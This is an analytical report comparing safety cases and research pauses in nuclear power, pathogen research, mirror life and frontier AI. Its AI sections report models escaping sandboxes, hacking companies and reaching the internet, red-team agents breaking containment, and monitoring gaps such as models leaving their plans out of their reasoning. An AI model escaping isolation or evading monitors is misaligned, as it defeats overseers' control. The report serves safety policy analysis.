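Their own sketch covers two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps to make weapons. For each, it lists controls to apply during development, at release and afterwards. They also recommend keeping a hazard log, which is a running record of every known danger, what the developer has done about it and who has accepted the remaining risk.

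Other industries have learned that a long safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that a plane with a 30-year record must be safe. Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety".

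The advice from Feakins and colleagues is less helpful for extinction, although they suggest that a principle British regulators often apply eases the problem of a harm so large that it seems infinite. The principle requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that a company can stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the principle gives an answer only after somebody has put a finite value on what would be lost.

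A safety case also can't replace an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or to calculate how likely and severe each one is. They propose that developers first build a risk model, then use its results as evidence in the safety case.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a structured safety argument before they begin frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This partly addresses the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for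 aviation or nuclear power.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a proposal under which the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

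The proposal also includes written dissents before a run starts, a statement of the remaining risk, and an investigation after each incident. Companies would keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents did. If a model turned out to be misaligned, they would also trace where they had used its output. Stopping the model might not remove the harm, because it may have helped produce training data for the next one.

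In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He shares the worry that any list of risks may leave some out. He also wants a company to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a barrier stops it or the model gives up. This is a good suggestion. An airline wouldn't ignore a near-collision just because the planes missed each other. Failed attempts are also much more common than disasters, so researchers can learn from them sooner.

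All three people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. Three vetoes are better than one, but the same commercial pressure could weaken all three.

### What the 2026 incidents showed about isolation

AI developers test models in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from one. Anthropic has had similar problems. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists headlines reporting that Anthropic admitted its model Claude had hacked three companies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 instances in which Anthropic and OpenAI models attempted attacks.

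These incidents show that isolation can fail when the isolated system is good at finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the new environments so that staff can find the gaps first.

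OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems check a model's actions and reasoning and send possible problems to people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models need.

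OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the developers already knew what had gone wrong when they improved the system. A separate incident in September was a fairer test. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the model had already reached the internet by then, so monitoring limited the damage after isolation had failed again.

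OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before use didn't cover. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and added safeguards before it restored limited use. An analysis of safe practice should call for the same steps after an incident, although tests will always be best at catching failures that have already happened.

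### What nuclear, biological and AI practice can each test

| Field | What people can test | What lacks good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Pumps, valves, backup power and the leak-tightness of the containment building | Rare events that disable many systems at once, and how staff will act in a severe accident |
| Biology | Filters, sterilisers, and the survival of weakened strains in the laboratory and in animals | Human error, and how an organism would behave outdoors over many years |
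| AI | Sandboxes, monitors and a model's behaviour, in thousands of trials | Whether a model behaves the same when it isn't in a test, and whether barriers will hold against a more capable one |

Nuclear engineers have the best evidence about individual barriers. They have records of failed parts and have simulated burst pipes in a small test reactor in Idaho. But nobody can subject a full-sized plant to a huge earthquake to see whether the cooling still works.

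Biologists can measure how quickly a weakened strain dies, but they can't release a dangerous organism to find out whether it would spread. Berg and colleagues recognized in 1975 that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in different natural environments, and that molecular biologists didn't usually study this, so they asked for joint work with ecologists. Much less would be known about a mirror bacterium, because every test of how the living organism behaves would require making it first.

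AI developers can easily repeat a test thousands of times, while neither of the other fields can test a serious accident that way. But AI developers' evidence goes out of date quickly, because a sandbox that held one model may not hold its successor. χ1776, by contrast, didn't get much better at surviving from one year to the next. A model may also search for flaws in its containment, which cooling water does not do. Monitoring has a similar problem, because it depends partly on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning. If a model learned to leave its plans out, several layers of monitoring could fail together.

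Scientists therefore have to revisit the analysis with every large gain in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from Greece, reports a similar proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. The first level would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models improve. The company suggests measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

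## When should a line of research be stopped?

If a safety analysis can't show that the work is acceptably safe, researchers can stop in one of three ways. A pause for assessment stops the work while someone finds out how dangerous it is. A conditional halt stops it until a particular safeguard exists. A permanent refusal means nobody should do the work, although strong new evidence could reopen the question. People call all three a "moratorium", but justifying each one takes a very different amount of evidence.

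### What each kind of stop needs

For a pause, someone has to describe a credible pathway to severe harm and a question that an assessment could settle in the time available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of research would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years, but has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. Going ahead saves 20,000 lives and costs an expected 10,000, for a net gain of 10,000. Refusing gains nothing. If a one-year pause would reveal for certain whether the accident would happen, the work could go ahead in the 90% of cases where it is safe. The expected gain is then

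0.9 × 19,000 = 17,100 lives.

So the pause is the best choice, even though the evidence is too weak to justify a refusal. But if nobody learns anything during the pause, the same choice has to be made again a year later, when the expected gain has fallen to 9,000.

A conditional halt makes sense when the existing barriers are too weak and better ones are possible. Whoever imposes it should name the test the new barriers must pass and who will judge the result. Otherwise, those who want to restart will decide for themselves when they have done enough.

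A permanent refusal gives up all the benefits of the work, so it needs a much stronger case:

- Severity. The harm would be an existential catastrophe, or at least a global one.
- Irreversibility. Nobody could undo the first failure and learn from it.
- No credible containment. The barriers that exist, or that someone could plausibly build, aren't good enough for a harm of that size.
- Small or replaceable benefits. The world would lose little, or could get most of the same benefits in a safer way.
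- A recognisable boundary. Researchers and inspectors can tell which experiments are on the wrong side of the line.

A stronger case on one of the first four can make up for a weaker case on another. For example, a more severe harm could justify giving up larger benefits. But a boundary is always necessary, because researchers can't obey a rule if they can't tell when they are about to break it.

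In practice, researchers and governments have rarely followed this scheme neatly:

| Stop | Who stopped | What stopped | What was to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2012 | The researchers | Certain H5N1 experiments | The end of 60 days | Work resumed after about a year |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | Federal funding for certain work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | A new policy, expected in 2015 | The pause ended in 2017 |
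| Gain-of-function, 2025 | US government | Federal funding for similar work on any pathogen | A new policy, then detailed guidance and a review body | Projects were still on hold in late November 2026 |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Scientists, then some funders | Attempts to make a mirror organism | Compelling evidence of safety | Nobody is close to making one |
| AI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | Stronger safeguards | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
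| AI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Repairs to its isolated test environments | Training resumed after 11 days |

### Gain-of-function research: pauses that outlast their deadlines

The 2012 pause followed experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers kept to it until January 2013, the month before the US government issued new rules. A voluntary pause can therefore hold for a year, at least in a small field where most people know one another.

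Two years later, a series of accidents at government laboratories made the government reconsider, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. It stopped funding projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread through the air between mammals. It could only withhold its own money, so it asked everyone else to stop voluntarily. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that this left many researchers unsure how to proceed.

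BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) gave 2015 as the expected end of the review, but the pause lasted until 2017. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions. Francis Collins, the head of NIH, called the other 11 "probably obsolete". The exceptions suggest that the pause was originally defined too broadly. For the other 11, a pause for assessment became a cancellation, although no one had decided that the experiments were too dangerous.

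In May 2025 an executive order led to another stop, this time covering dangerous gain-of-function work on any infectious agent or toxin. NIH ended support for such work by foreign groups in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest until a new policy took effect, according to the University of Maine's summary of the agency's notice. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, cautiously supported the order, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that other experts found its wording vague and overly broad.

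The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, took more than 14 months to produce. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Research that merely might produce such an outcome can be funded only after an independent body confirms that it isn't dangerous in this sense.

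If funded researchers find that their work may have become dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding if they fail to recognise the danger. This penalty gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it may also deter them from useful experiments when they can't tell whether the work would count as dangerous. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Critics in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

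NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The guidance for institutions was due within 120 days, by 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School still listed the guidance as something to watch for and the projects as paused. By then the projects had been on hold for about a year and a half, and much of that time had gone into writing rules rather than studying the danger. A better pause would have an expiry date, after which the government would have to either renew it and give reasons or let the work resume.

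### Mirror life: refusing before anyone can do it

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no power to stop the research. *Mirror Life*, Todd Kuiken's 2025 briefing for the US Congress, reports that they called for a moratorium on creating mirror life until there is "compelling evidence for reassurance", and for a public discussion of whether the research should go ahead at all. Though conditional, the proposed moratorium is close to a refusal, because the most direct evidence about a living mirror bacterium would require making one.

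Concern about mirror cells has had some effect on funding. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design and build them. A 2026 US government policy classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the government no longer funds it. The ban, which is in a footnote, doesn't cover privately funded work. According to the policy, stopping that work would require a new law.

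International bodies have made recommendations rather than binding rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread with catastrophic results. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title, but he adds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult.

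The creation of a living mirror cell is an easy stopping point to recognise, but it may come too late. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment and defence become impossible. By then, many laboratories might have all the parts needed to make such a cell, and the last step could be quick.

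Stopping the research early, by banning all mirror molecules, would block useful medicines. Many drugs stop working because enzymes break them down or the immune system attacks them. A mirror version of a drug molecule can avoid both problems and last longer in the body. Most mirror molecules also don't pose the danger that a mirror bacterium does. A single mirror protein, for example, can't reproduce, so it can't spread on its own.

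The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which Ting Zhu wants for drug discovery and Andrew Ellington suggested might be a red line. Both have in mind that it could make any mirror protein, including the proteins of a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project to work out which steps matter most, because there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

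One way to choose a stopping point is to compare the time left after each step with the time governments would need to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mirror ribosome is eight years away, a mirror cell would take two more years, and negotiating and enforcing an international agreement takes five. If governments waited for the ribosome before starting talks, the agreement would take effect three years after the first cell could be made. They could still allow work on the ribosome, but they would have to start negotiating at least three years before it was finished. They could also restrict combinations of parts instead of single parts, for example by allowing a ribosome that makes drugs in a test tube but not one that can make copies of itself.

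*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times, proposes limiting work aimed at mirror life without restricting work on useful molecules. A rule based on aims is easy to apply when researchers state their aims honestly, as the 2019 grant holders did. But it can't stop someone who builds each part for a respectable reason and assembles them later, so it needs a limit on the parts as well.

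### AI: conditional halts that lasted days or weeks

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities that month and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

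OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training and internal use of its most capable models. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted on 1 October.

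This was a good use of a halt, because it answered a specific question quickly. The search even found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use. But the company that wanted to restart also decided when it was safe. Three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

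At the September restart, OpenAI had evidence that its repaired environments could contain its existing models. That evidence didn't establish that they would contain a much more capable successor, or that anyone should build one, so it didn't settle the question of existential risk. A stronger restart condition would have required an outside team to confirm the repairs, and a new halt whenever a model showed that it could defeat them.

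### Will others simply continue?

If only one country or company stops, the work may continue elsewhere. Kuiken warns that a US-only moratorium could encourage scientists to move abroad. In mirror biology, a US funding ban doesn't apply to Zhu's laboratory in China.

How much risk a laboratory removes by stopping alone depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If one stops, the total annual chance falls from about 4.9% to about 3.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. But if the danger is that somebody will eventually finish the same invention, and a rival is six months behind, stopping alone may delay it by only six months. That delay could still be worthwhile if people use it to reach an agreement.

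There is some evidence that researchers will stop together. Scientists widely accepted the recombinant-DNA halt of 1974, and bird flu researchers continued their pause long after the planned 60 days. But both groups expected to resume. Permanently refusing to do the research is a greater commitment, which is why the RAND strategy summarised by Homeland Security News Wire recommends that the United States work with China from the start. It warns that an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was supposed to prevent.

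### Will a ban drive the work out of sight?

The worry that research could continue in secret is reasonable, because the Soviet weapons programme secretly used genetic engineering in the 1970s. The US policy on gain-of-function research also allows some work to be less visible. Institutions that receive federal money must report similar work funded by others, but those that receive none are only encouraged to set up equivalent oversight.

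A project is easier to hide when it is cheap and uses common materials. A small virus experiment might be hard to notice, while a mirror cell would need years of specialised chemistry and unusual supplies. The *Straits Times* article on mirror life recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help detect such a project. From 13 July 2027, federally funded US researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The requirement doesn't bind private buyers, and a screen designed to recognise known pathogens might need changes to catch an order for mirror components.

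A ban can make secret research harder by taking away grants, publications and colleagues, though it can't make it impossible. It may hinder AI research less, because a company can train a model privately with its own money. Outsiders know about the 2026 pauses mainly because the companies announced them.

### Do early alarms cost trust?

Kuiken reports that some researchers doubted that it was wise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. If the fear turns out to be wrong, people may pay less attention to the next warning. Exaggeration adds to this risk. According to the KZ24 report, frightening retellings often leave out that mirror life doesn't exist.

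But scientists can't wait for proof when the proof would be the disaster. Acting early also disrupts less, because few people have yet built careers or companies around the work. The mirror-life warning says a moratorium would have minimal impact on beneficial research. Scientists can limit the damage to trust by saying how uncertain they are and what evidence would change their minds, then relaxing the restrictions if that evidence arrives, as happened with recombinant DNA.

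### Why restraint came more easily in mirror biology

Mirror biologists had less to give up. A mirror cell is probably at least ten years away, and Kuiken reports that making one within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Nobody sells a product that depends on a mirror cell. Few laboratories have the skills to make one, and most of them rely on public or charitable funders, who can withdraw their money.

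AI companies already have customers, and each new model brings in money that can help pay for the next. Several companies compete, so any that paused for long could lose its position. The benefits of advanced AI are also much larger than those of mirror cells, and harder to replace. Drug developers can use mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, but it is much harder to tell which uses of advanced AI don't need more capable models. AI research also has no agreed boundary like the creation of a living mirror cell, because capability increases gradually and a new model may gain several abilities at once.

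The agreement on mirror life is therefore weak evidence that biologists are more cautious than AI developers. It is easy to give up something nobody can yet make. Even so, the RAND strategy says some scientists may pursue mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risks. If the cost fell to a few million dollars, or someone found a valuable drug that only a mirror cell could produce, biologists would face much of the pressure that AI companies face now.
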